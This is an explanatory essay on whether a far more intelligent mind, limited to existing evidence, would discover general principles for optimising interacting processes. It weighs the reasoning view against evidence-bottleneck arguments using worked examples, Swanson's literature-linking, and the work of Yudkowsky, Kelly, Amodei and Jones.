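# Whether greater intelligence alone would uncover cross-domain principles for optimising interacting processes

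## What the question asks

Optimisation means choosing the best available option by some stated measure. Much of science takes this form. *OptScientist* (Ma, Liang and Zhu, 2026) lists examples from statistical physics, where a system at equilibrium is in its state of lowest energy or free energy, and from evolutionary biology, the study of human decisions and macroeconomics. A few mathematical results about optimisation hold in several fields, and nobody knows how many more could be found in evidence already collected. The question is whether a mind that reasons far better than any human, but gathers no new evidence, would find them. It is mainly about processes that affect one another, because improving each one separately can make the overall result worse.

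In their university course *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe break every optimisation problem into the same three parts. The variables are the things someone can set, the objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise, and the constraints are the limits the solution must stay within. In one of their examples, a shopper chooses amounts of various foods to get the lowest bill while meeting a minimum for each nutrient. Without the nutrient requirements, the cheapest basket is an empty one, so the objective means little until someone states the constraints.

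A local optimum is the best option among those close to it, and a global optimum is the best of all. If a commuter tries leaving ten minutes earlier and ten minutes later and finds her usual bus the quickest, that bus is a local optimum, but the train may be quicker still. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out that methods which search near a starting guess are fast but do not show how far away the global optimum is. But in convex problems, which are shaped roughly like a single bowl, every local optimum is also global. It can be hard to tell whether a problem is convex. In their example of lamps lighting a surface, a rule that no ten lamps may draw more than half the total power leaves the problem easy to solve, while a rule that at most half the lamps may be on makes it extremely difficult.

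Processes interact when the best setting of one depends on the setting of another. Two cooks with separate kitchens can plan their meals independently, but if they share an oven, the best time for one to bake bread depends on when the other bakes fish. *Decomposition Methods*, Boyd's lectures on splitting large problems into smaller ones, covers two ways this happens. The processes may draw on a common resource, like the oven, or depend on a common setting, like the thermostat in a shared office.

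### Two processes and six units

Suppose process A turns x units of a resource into an output of 12x − x², and process B turns y units into 8y − y². The two processes share 6 units, and their outputs count equally. Each extra unit given to either process adds less output than the one before. For A, the first unit adds 11, the second 9 and the third 7.

| Division of the 6 units | Output of A | Output of B | Total |
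|---|---|---|---|
| A takes its own best amount (x = 6, y = 0) | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| B takes its own best amount (x = 2, y = 4) | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Equal split (x = 3, y = 3) | 27 | 15 | 42 |
| Optimum (x = 4, y = 2) | 32 | 12 | 44 |

A manager who looked only at A would take all 6 units, since A's output peaks there, and one who looked only at B would take 4. Either choice yields 8 fewer units of combined output than the best division.

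If a small amount of the resource moves from B to A, A gains at the rate 12 − 2x and B loses at the rate 8 − 2y. As long as these rates differ, moving some of the resource can improve the division, so at the optimum 12 − 2x = 8 − 2y. Since x + y = 6, x = 4 and y = 2, and both rates equal 4.

That common rate is the shadow price of the resource, or Lagrange multiplier. It is the gain in the objective per extra unit of the resource, for small increases. A tenth of a unit more raises the best total by 0.395, or nearly 4 per unit, but a whole extra unit raises it by only 3.5 because returns keep falling.

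Now suppose each manager pays 4 for every unit their process uses. A's manager keeps 12x − x² − 4x, which is 8x − x², and does best at x = 4. B's manager keeps 8y − y² − 4y, which is 4y − y², and does best at y = 2. The two requests add up to exactly 6. Neither manager needs to know the other's formula, or even that the other process exists.

Someone has to find the price. In the simple procedure Boyd describes, whoever sets it raises it when requests exceed the supply, lowers it when they fall short, and never lets it go below zero. They need to know only the sum of the requests. In this example, the managers together request 10 units when the resource is free, which is 4 too many. If the price rises each time by half the excess, it goes to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. Boyd adds that the right price does not always produce the right division. If A and B each yielded a flat 4 per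 unit, both managers would be indifferent at a price of 4 and could ask for any amount. The falling returns in the example prevent this.

### What counts as a cross-domain principle

More generally, when processes with diminishing returns share a scarce resource, the total return is greatest when every process that uses the resource would gain equally from a little more of it. Setting a single price for the resource can bring this about. The algebra is the same whether the resource is fuel, a nutrient or machine time, and shadow prices are used well outside economics. A cross-domain principle is a piece of mathematics of this kind that gives new predictions or better solutions in at least two fields, rather than just renaming what each field already knew. A candidate has to pass three tests.

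The first requirement is that the same mathematics holds in at least two fields, meaning that one equation, with its symbols reinterpreted, describes both. A similarity in wording, such as saying that a beehive and a stock market both "balance supply and demand", is not enough.

The second is a new prediction or a better solution. The pricing rule passes in the toy example because it implies that with 8 units the division should be 5 and 3, and that with fewer than 2 units B should get nothing, neither of which is obvious from the six-unit case. The biophysicist William Bialek sets a similar standard for biology in *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026). He argues that a claim that living systems maximise some quantity counts as a principle only if it defines the quantity exactly and explains what limits it. Ideally, someone can also measure how close real organisms come to the limit,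 and the claim should yield predictions that independent experiments can check.

His classic case is the insect eye, which has many small lenses. On a head of radius R, a lens of width d covers an angle of about d/R, so smaller lenses give a finer image. But light of wavelength λ spreads as it passes through a small opening, which blurs the image by an angle of about λ/d and favours larger lenses. The best compromise makes the two angles about equal, which gives d ≈ √(λR). For green light and a head one millimetre in radius, that is about 22 thousandths of a millimetre. The formula has no adjustable numbers, and it predicts that an insect with four times the head radius should have lenses twice as wide. In 1952 Horace Barlow checked the square-root rule on insects of many sizes from a Cambridge museum and found that it held. Richard Feynman later compared the formula with a single species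 of bee and found agreement to about 10 per cent. The formula clearly passes the second test, but as it stands it is only about eyes, so it leaves the first test open.

The third test, that a principle should do more than change the names, is the easiest to fail without noticing. Ma and colleagues write a law of optimisation as "maximise an objective, subject to constraints", and note that a broad class of scientific laws fits this form. The form alone has almost no content, because any outcome maximises something, such as the negative of the distance from that outcome. Their program, which searches data for laws of this form, came close to this example when given central-bank decisions. It found that policy minimises the squared distance from a hidden target. Such a law can still have content if it passes the second test, and Ma and colleagues report that this one predicts decisions outside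 the training data about as well as the leading alternatives.

### Greater intelligence, and what "alone" excludes

Intelligence has several parts, and more of one need not bring more of another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides it into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from more than a century of human test results. These abilities include speed at simple mental tasks, several kinds of memory, general knowledge, and "on-the-spot" reasoning about problems that learned routines cannot solve. Reasoning includes induction, defined as "discovering the underlying principles or rules that determine a phenomenon's behavior", which is very nearly the ability in question here. One system can score very differently across the ten abilities. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, earned full marks for mathematics on the paper's scale and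 zero for storing new long-term memories.

Each kind of improvement would help a search for principles in its own way. A faster mind can check more candidates in a day. A mind with a larger working memory can consider dozens of coupled processes at once, where a human has to simplify. Broader knowledge makes it easier to notice that an equation in an ecology journal is the same as one in a circuit design manual, since few people read both. Deeper reasoning allows a mind to follow a longer argument or form a concept that nobody has formed before. Success through one of these is poor evidence about the others, since a program that finds a good design by checking a billion designs may have demonstrated only speed.

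The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a coarser distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarised in the discussion guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The boundary between speed and quality is disputable because a person with enough paper and unlimited time could carry out any computation by hand. The dispute hardly matters for a discovery that would take that person a million years. In its most generous version, the question is what a mind with all these advantages would still lack.

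"Alone" then excludes new observations and experiments, including any the mind might ask someone else to do. It allows reading everything ever published, reanalysing recorded data, proving theorems, and running simulations of known equations for as long as the computers keep working. Simulation counts as reasoning because its results follow from its equations and inputs. Measuring Barlow's insects was a new observation, even though the specimens were already in museum drawers. If an earlier naturalist had published a table of head and lens sizes, a mind with no access to the museum could have made the same check.

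### Finding, proving and confirming

Someone could try the seven whole-number divisions in the two-process example and find that 4 and 2 does best, but this would leave open whether some fractional division does better. The shadow price of 4 can be used to prove that none does. A's output minus 4 times the resource it uses is never more than 16, and the same quantity for B is never more than 4. Since the two processes share 6 units, the amount subtracted comes to 24 in total. No division can therefore produce more than 16 + 4 + 24 = 44, which is what the division into 4 and 2 produces.

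None of this shows that any real pair of processes, in a cell or a factory, divides its resources that way. Confirming a principle in nature is separate work from deriving it, and Bialek's study of how flies see motion shows how the two are connected. A fly has to use the light reaching its eye to estimate how fast the scene is moving. Mathematically, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is always the average of all the possible speeds, weighted by how probable each one is given the data. The formula for that average depends on the noise in the signals and on the scenes that flies meet. With little noise, the best estimate is the change in brightness over time divided by the change across space. With more noise, it comes from multiplying the signals of neighbouring receptors, a rule that two researchers inferred in the 1950s from the behaviour of beetles.

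In the early work, Bialek and a colleague had to guess the statistics of natural scenes. Other collaborators later built a camera with 187 pixels arranged like a fly's eye and carried it through the woods. Most of what it recorded fell in the range where multiplying is best. A detailed comparison with the responses of the fly's neurons is still to come.

In the two-process example, an equal split reaches 42 out of 44, or 95 per cent of the maximum, so even an accurate measurement of a total near 44 would be weak evidence that anything had optimised the division. Bialek reports a similar case in the retina, where his group calculated that randomly scattered receptors perform only a few per cent worse than a perfectly regular array over a wide range of conditions. Checking the settings themselves, here whether A receives twice as much as B, is a stronger test.

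A mind confined to existing evidence could thus find a principle and, if the principle is mathematical, prove it. It could confirm that a principle holds in nature only if someone had already recorded the right measurements. Three views differ mainly on how much this restriction matters. On the reasoning view, existing evidence still holds many undiscovered principles, and better reasoning would find them. On the evidence view, discovery is held back by a lack of observations and experiments rather than by poor reasoning. On the limits view, mathematics allows few optimisation principles that are both general and useful, however intelligent the mind looking for them.

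## The case that better reasoning would find what humans have missed

Supporters of the reasoning view claim that people extract only a small part of the information in their evidence. They add that related findings are scattered across separate literatures, that specialisation keeps each researcher from seeing most of them, and that human brains are probably far from the best possible reasoners. Each claim could be true without the others, and each calls for a different improvement in the mind doing the searching.

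### How much a short record contains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), to argue that humans waste evidence. In its world the average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars start to brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes stop after about a month and a half, by which time they have delivered 4,194,304 bits, or yes-or-no signals.

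Analysts notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are alike and that the sequence almost repeats after 512 groups, so they arrange it as a grid. After years of work, they have two main theories. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. To check that the theories do more than fit the data, teachers show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and test whether the students' models predict the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automaton theory. By the fifth grid, the analysts receive almost exactly what they expect.

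The grids are frames of a video, sent by beings who think far more slowly than the people of Earth. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have the same advantage over us. He claims that if it watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

On average, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so ten answers can pick out one possibility in 1,024, and 27 answers, or 27 bits, can pick out one in a hundred million. In an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that a theorist needs about this much evidence just to find a hypothesis worth testing, before trying to confirm it. Four typed characters hold more than 27 bits, and one uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds more than 7 million. Yudkowsky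 accepts that repeated information counts only once and that a bit unrelated to some quantity gives no information about it, but he thinks the remaining limit is still far above anything humans achieve.

His standard for perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. It would need infinite computing power, so no mind could carry it out in full. In its usual form, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's starting weight. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out about a thousand times less likely, and must assign the data a probability about a thousand times higher to become equally likely.

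If two theories predict every recorded observation equally well, the data cannot favour either one. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist uses this to dispute the claim that a superintelligence could work out general relativity from webcam footage. The footage shows apples speeding up as they fall, but they would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if objects simply sped up whenever nothing held them. The correct explanation, that masses attract one another, requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. The video could not show two apples attracting each other either, because a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. Watching for longer would help little, since the two-thousandth frame mostly repeats the ones before it.

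A reader replied that Newton's law and general relativity predict the same fall, so only simplicity can separate them, and that Einstein's equation may be about as simple as Newton's. The physicist answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is easier to compute. Part of this dispute is about which language a mind uses to write its theories. A standard theorem about Solomonoff induction shows that changing the programming language changes the length of any theory by no more than a fixed amount, however much data arrives. That amount hardly matters with a vast record, but it could decide which theory ranks as simpler when there are only three frames. The physicist had also carefully chosen the article's pictures of an apple and some grass, which were computer graphics made with software that contained neither law of gravity.

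The objection is convincing for three frames of video but weaker for the whole scientific record, because much of that record comes from experiments that separated one cause from another. A mind with access to it could read how Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two balls, instead of guessing at gravity from a video of falling apples.

Yudkowsky's story also supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. A planet full of Einsteins spent ten years reasoning about the first grid and cut an enormous number of possible theories down to two, but needed new data to choose between them. A mind limited to the existing evidence could not have made that choice.

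In another essay, *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a kind of reasoning closer to what a search for cross-domain principles needs. On his account, Einstein reached general relativity mainly by asking what the known laws of physics had in common and what a further law of the same character would look like. Evidence about one subject thus narrowed the theories worth considering in another. In the same way, if optimal processes in five fields followed a common pattern, that pattern would be evidence about a sixth before anyone measured it. Yudkowsky warns that people remember whoever reached the truth first from the least evidence and forget the armchair reasoners who failed. He doubts that luck explains Einstein, who succeeded several times, but one man's successes do not show how often the method works.

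### Findings that nobody has read together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published findings but that nobody has published. Suppose one group of articles shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. If neither group cites the other, and no third article cites both, nobody may have asked whether A affects C.

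Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers tighten until blood stops flowing. One set of articles reported that dietary fish oil changes the blood in several ways, including making it less viscous. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's can have abnormally viscous blood and that changes like those might help them. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's. Together, the two sets suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed in print.

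Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a trial in 1988 and published it in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and cooled the patients' hands in water. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to 46 within six weeks. Among patients with no underlying disease, the cold stopped causing attacks in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit.

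In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989), Swanson wrote that the result supported his main point about unconnected literatures. Later evidence was less favourable to the treatment. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (2009), a review that pooled randomised trials, included three of essential fatty acids, the family that includes fish oil's active ingredients. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements studied, though most of the trials it covered were of poor quality. Swanson found a question worth testing, but on this evidence the answer is still uncertain four decades after he raised it.

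*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) described seven cases found with Swanson's method and a program that helped to find them. The program took the titles of articles on A and on C from a medical database of 8 million records and listed the words they shared, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. An expert then looked for links worth following. One case connected magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect links, and more than a dozen research groups later reported either low magnesium in migraine or improvement with supplements. Another suggested that indomethacin, a drug that seemed to protect against Alzheimer's disease, might worsen confusion in some patients.

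Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, repeated the fish-oil discovery with their own computer methods. But they knew what they were looking for, and seven published cases do not show how many plausible links did not lead to a discovery. Swanson and Smalheiser present a link as a suggestion to investigate, because A can affect B and B can affect C without A noticeably affecting C.

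The number of possible links between specialities grows much faster than the number of specialities. A thousand specialities form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form almost two million. No community of readers could work through them all, so it would be surprising if no useful links remained to be found. A link can also be more useful in mathematics than in medicine, where it has to be tested in patients. If two fields use the same equation under the same conditions, every theorem about it holds in both.

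### What specialisation costs

The economist Benjamin Jones explains why so few people read widely enough to find such links. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrower specialists need more collaborators.

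Jones checked this against American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent grew by about 17 per cent per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move from one technical field to another. Each trend could have other causes, such as cheaper communication for larger teams, but Jones's account predicts all three. It also predicts larger teams and more specialised inventors in fields with more to learn, and he found both patterns in the data.

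These findings support the case for broader knowledge more directly than the case for greater intelligence. If the obstacle is the time it takes to learn a second field, a mind that could learn one in an afternoon would overcome it even if it reasoned no better than a good graduate student. The fish-oil link also depended on breadth, and a medical student could follow every step of the reasoning. Large teams do not fully replace a broad mind, because someone on the team has to realise there is a question to ask a colleague.

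Finding cross-domain principles probably takes more than broad knowledge, though. Swanson's program found links through shared words, but researchers in different fields often give the same mathematics different names, such as "shadow price" and "Lagrange multiplier". Someone who knows both literatures still has to reduce each problem to its variables, objective and constraints to see the similarity, which takes abstraction as well as reading. Jones's evidence does not show how much further a better reasoner would get at this step.

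### How far away the ceiling might be

People have broadly similar brains, yet a few people account for a large share of the important discoveries. The last argument in the case is that if such small differences matter so much, a mind well outside the human range might discover far more than any person has.

A small advantage in accuracy could grow over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a discovery takes 100 steps in a row, and any wrong step ruins the attempt. Someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the chain about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent, more than one attempt in three succeeds. But the gain depends on how accurate the reasoner already is and how long the chain is. With only ten steps, someone who is right 99 per cent of the time already succeeds in about nine attempts out of ten, so perfect reasoning could add little.

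The record of who discovered what exaggerates these differences. If one of two researchers working on the same problems is 5 per cent faster, she publishes first every time and gets all the credit, although without her the world would have waited only 5 per cent longer. Yudkowsky's own estimate in *Einstein's Speed* is also a problem for the argument. He guesses that one person in a million has the raw intelligence to be a world-class genius, which implies at least six thousand potential Einsteins alive at once. If so many people have the ability but so few make discoveries on that scale, much of the difference must come from something else. Likely candidates are education, opportunity, choice of problem and the evidence available at the time.

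The technology writer Kevin Kelly has asked why humans could not already be at or near maximum intelligence. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies with a list of limits on the human brain that come from biology rather than from reasoning. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a larger brain uses more energy and produces more heat. Smaller neurons could be packed closer together, but human neurons are already near the size at which they start to fire at random. Evolution also selected people for having children and getting along in groups, which is a different task from finding laws of nature.

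This is good evidence that better reasoners are possible, but it does not show how much more they would discover, which depends on the problem. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a child who has learned never to lose. Go programs, however, far surpassed the best human players, so centuries of expert play had left a great deal to find. Because Go's rules are fixed and fully known, a program can create its own practice games without observing the outside world. Mathematics and the simulation of known equations are similar, and the argument from human limits is strongest there. It is weaker for a problem such as how an unstudied cell divides its resources, because some of the rules may still be unknown.

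### Whether another mind could understand more

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no machine could have a higher kind of understanding than humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares them with general-purpose computers, which differ in speed and size but can all run the same programs if given enough time and memory. In his view, a person could likewise come to understand anything an AI could explain, using paper and machines to make up for a slow brain and a poor memory.

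Deutsch also disagrees with Yudkowsky about where theories come from. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people invent explanations and then criticise them, and that nobody can extract a theory from data by following a procedure. If that is right, the number of bits in a webcam frame is a poor predictor of how soon a mind would think of relativity, because the hard part is inventing the explanation.

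Deutsch compares people with computers, but being able to carry out any computation does not show that one can understand any explanation. A person could work through a Go program's calculations by hand and arrive at its move without understanding why the move is good. Deutsch therefore needs a further argument. Even if he is right, the reasoning view loses little in practice, because speed and memory alone could still put a machine far ahead.

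Other thinkers hold that some truths are permanently beyond human understanding. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which the human mind is not equipped to solve. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, however long it trains. The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this kind of limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), where he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory. He believed that humans are cognitively closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

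If closure holds, and some truths are beyond human understanding, the boldest version of the reasoning view would be that a differently built mind could find principles no human could have thought of. Closure is hard to test, because people cannot tell a truth they have not yet understood from one they never will. It matters less for cross-domain principles than for consciousness, because people could check a principle's predictions, and a computer could check its proof line by line, even if nobody saw why it was true. The machine might also have limits of its own, and one that learned its concepts from human writing could share some human blind spots.

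### What would count against the reasoning view

If existing evidence holds many undiscovered principles, past discoveries should often have come long after the evidence for them was complete. A historian could check this by comparing the date of each discovery with the date of the last observation it needed. Gaps of decades would suggest that people had been slow to reason, rather than that they had lacked the data, as they probably had if most discoveries closely followed a new instrument or measurement.

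The view also predicts that a strong reasoner given only the evidence available at some earlier date would reach results that people found later, without producing thousands of guesses for someone who knows the answer to choose from. Better reasoners should also get further with the same evidence. Today's language models have already read more widely than any person, so what AI systems find can help show how much wide reading achieves without deeper reasoning.

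To support this view, newly proposed links between fields would have to pass tests more often than the hunches of ordinary experts, with all failures counted. It would be evidence against the view if a machine produced thousands of correct analogies but no new predictions or better solutions. It would also be evidence against the view if increasingly strong reasoners all stopped at the same few rival theories and made progress only when someone supplied a new measurement, as the analysts in Yudkowsky's story did when the second grid arrived.

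## The case that evidence, not reasoning, sets the pace

The analysts in Yudkowsky's story could not choose between their last two theories until a second grid arrived. People who hold the evidence view think much of science is in the same position. They argue that a far better mind would soon learn all it could from the existing evidence, and would then have to wait, like everyone else, for cells to grow and for engineers to build instruments.

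### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues against the belief that intelligence alone sets the pace of discovery, which he calls "thinkism". He responds to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and within days has molecular machines that can build better ones. Kelly objects that this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading every paper on the subject and thinking hard, because the papers do not contain the answer. The necessary experiments take days, months or years, and thinking faster does not speed up living cells. Likewise, he argues, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

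Kelly accepts that such an AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. His argument shows that some answers are missing from the record, which is weaker than his claim that thinking alone cannot solve these problems. Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease through reading alone, although it took a trial to test the link.

The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar position by asking what intelligence is. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, disputes the idea that machines could design ever smarter machines until they far surpassed human intelligence. He rejects the picture of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow without limit whatever its situation. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. Jebari and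 Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, likewise distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He said he knew of no leading supporter of the intelligence explosion idea who thought problem-solving could go on regardless of the environment. He also noted that human Go masters learn from a vast store of past games, whereas the program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and far surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. That is good evidence that a mind can sometimes do without inherited culture. But the mind in question here would have that culture and lack only a laboratory. Go doesn't require a laboratory, so AlphaGo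 Zero doesn't show that such a mind could do without one.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force with too few planes gains little from another pilot. In economists' terms, the marginal return to pilots, meaning the extra output from one more, is low. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

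He lists five limiting factors. The outside world is slow, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, clinical-trial rules and people's habits cause delays. Finally, physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

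Chaotic systems show most clearly how little extra intelligence can add without better measurements. Suppose any error in the measured position of an orbiting body grows tenfold every year. An astronomer who measures the position a thousand times more precisely gains only three more years of reliable forecasts. One who reasons perfectly from the old measurement can forecast no further than an accurate calculation already allows.

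Amodei nevertheless expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, but he is very sceptical that it could bring a century of progress in one year.

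In his forecast, Amodei imagines AI designing experiments and running them through robots or human assistants. He says the most common misconception is that he means a tool for analysing data. He also thinks researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn "things that can't be deduced logically". So his view of what intelligence alone could achieve is closer to Kelly's than his forecast suggests.

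### More papers without faster progress

A shortage of data is not the only possible bottleneck. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss others in *Could AI slow science?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in July 2025. They begin with what they call the production-progress paradox. The rate at which scientists publish papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, when Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.

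These measures have flaws. One, which uses citations to identify disruptive papers, misses AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. Still, several different measures support the same conclusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that publishing too many papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many, so when too many new ones appear, they return to the famous ones. Universities also reward researchers who publish often over those who take risks. If they are right, using AI to write more papers would not speed up science, because the bottleneck is elsewhere.

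This supports the evidence view only in part. It suggests that more output from the present system would not bring more discovery, but the obstacle is limited human attention, which would not hold back a mind that could read everything. One of their examples supports the reasoning view. The Earth-centred and Sun-centred systems predicted the planets about equally well, so astronomers could not choose between them by accuracy, and the Sun-centred one won because it was simpler.

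### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent on experiments and 60 on reasoning. If reasoning becomes ten times faster, the 60 days shrink to 6 and the project takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast reasoning leaves the 40 days of experiments, so the project can never go more than 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for this project and two others.

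| Share of time spent on experiments | Reasoning 10 times faster | Reasoning 100 times faster | Infinitely fast reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law. It assumes that the project still needs the same experiments and that the thinking and the experiments don't overlap. If the team already thinks while the experiments run, faster thinking saves even less.

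### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones, whose patent study supports the case for broader knowledge, has since built a more general model. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them as well as it can. In this model, the benefit from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

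A number called θ (theta) represents the bottlenecks by determining how the outputs of separate tasks average into overall progress. When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, so excellence at one task makes up for weakness at another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one output grows without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never rises above 2.

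Suppose machines account for a share s of research spending and become λ times as productive. If θ is below zero, the rate of progress at first rises by a factor of

η = [1 − s(1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

With θ = −1, b is ½, and the formula simplifies to η = 1/[1 − s(1 − 1/√λ)]². Jones sets s at one-third, because wages account for about two-thirds of research spending. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 2.04 if machines become 100 times as productive, and by a factor of 2.25 if they become infinitely productive.

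The 2.25 is 1.5 times 1.5. The first 1.5 comes from getting the machines' tasks done at no cost, which saves a third of the budget. The second comes from spending that third on the remaining tasks. The 100-day project had no second gain, because days saved on reasoning do not make a cell culture grow faster. Jones's higher ceilings therefore apply where money can speed up the remaining work.

Many research machines, such as microscopes and centrifuges, are not intelligent. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44. Whether AI can take over tasks that people do now matters much more. With infinitely productive machines, the limit is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks and 225 if it takes over nine-tenths.

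These figures depend heavily on θ. In 2019 Jones and a colleague, Mohammad Ahmadpoor, estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found it below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median one. But they used differences between people rather than between machines, so applying the estimate to AI requires an extra assumption. As an informal check, Jones notes that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy dramatically faster.

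Jones expects the gain from superintelligence to vary widely between fields. Nearly every task in pure mathematics is reasoning, so a superintelligence could speed up progress there enormously. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work, the gain might be only modest. A search for cross-domain principles includes both kinds of work, since deriving a principle is mathematics and confirming it in real cells is laboratory biology.

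The model implies a harsher limit on intelligence alone when θ is zero or less. A project then makes no progress if some share of its tasks produces nothing, however well the rest goes. A mind without access to new experiments would therefore make no progress on any project that still needed them, though it could work at full speed on one that did not. What it could discover depends on how many undiscovered principles can be found without new experiments, a number the model does not provide.

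### What the existing record could still yield

Supporters of the reasoning view think people have underused the data they already have. A coin-tossing example in Yudkowsky's MIRI reply helps show when this could be true. Suppose a coin lands heads with some fixed but unknown frequency. After M heads and N tails, a rule from the eighteenth century puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). If the true frequency is 73 per cent, the rule will probably reach about three-quarters within a dozen tosses and come close to 73 per cent after a couple of hundred. A genius with no other information could hardly do better. After 200 tosses the typical error is still about 3 percentage points, and only more tosses will reduce it.

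Now suppose the record repeats heads, tails, tails. The same rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every toss. Better reasoning helps here because the record contains a regularity that the rule cannot express. Nobody knows how much of the scientific record is like this second coin.

Amodei thinks a good deal of biology is like the second. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists now use to edit genes. He writes that they had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. But part of the delay was due to missing evidence. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s, but only experiments published in 2007 showed that bacteria use them to resist viruses.

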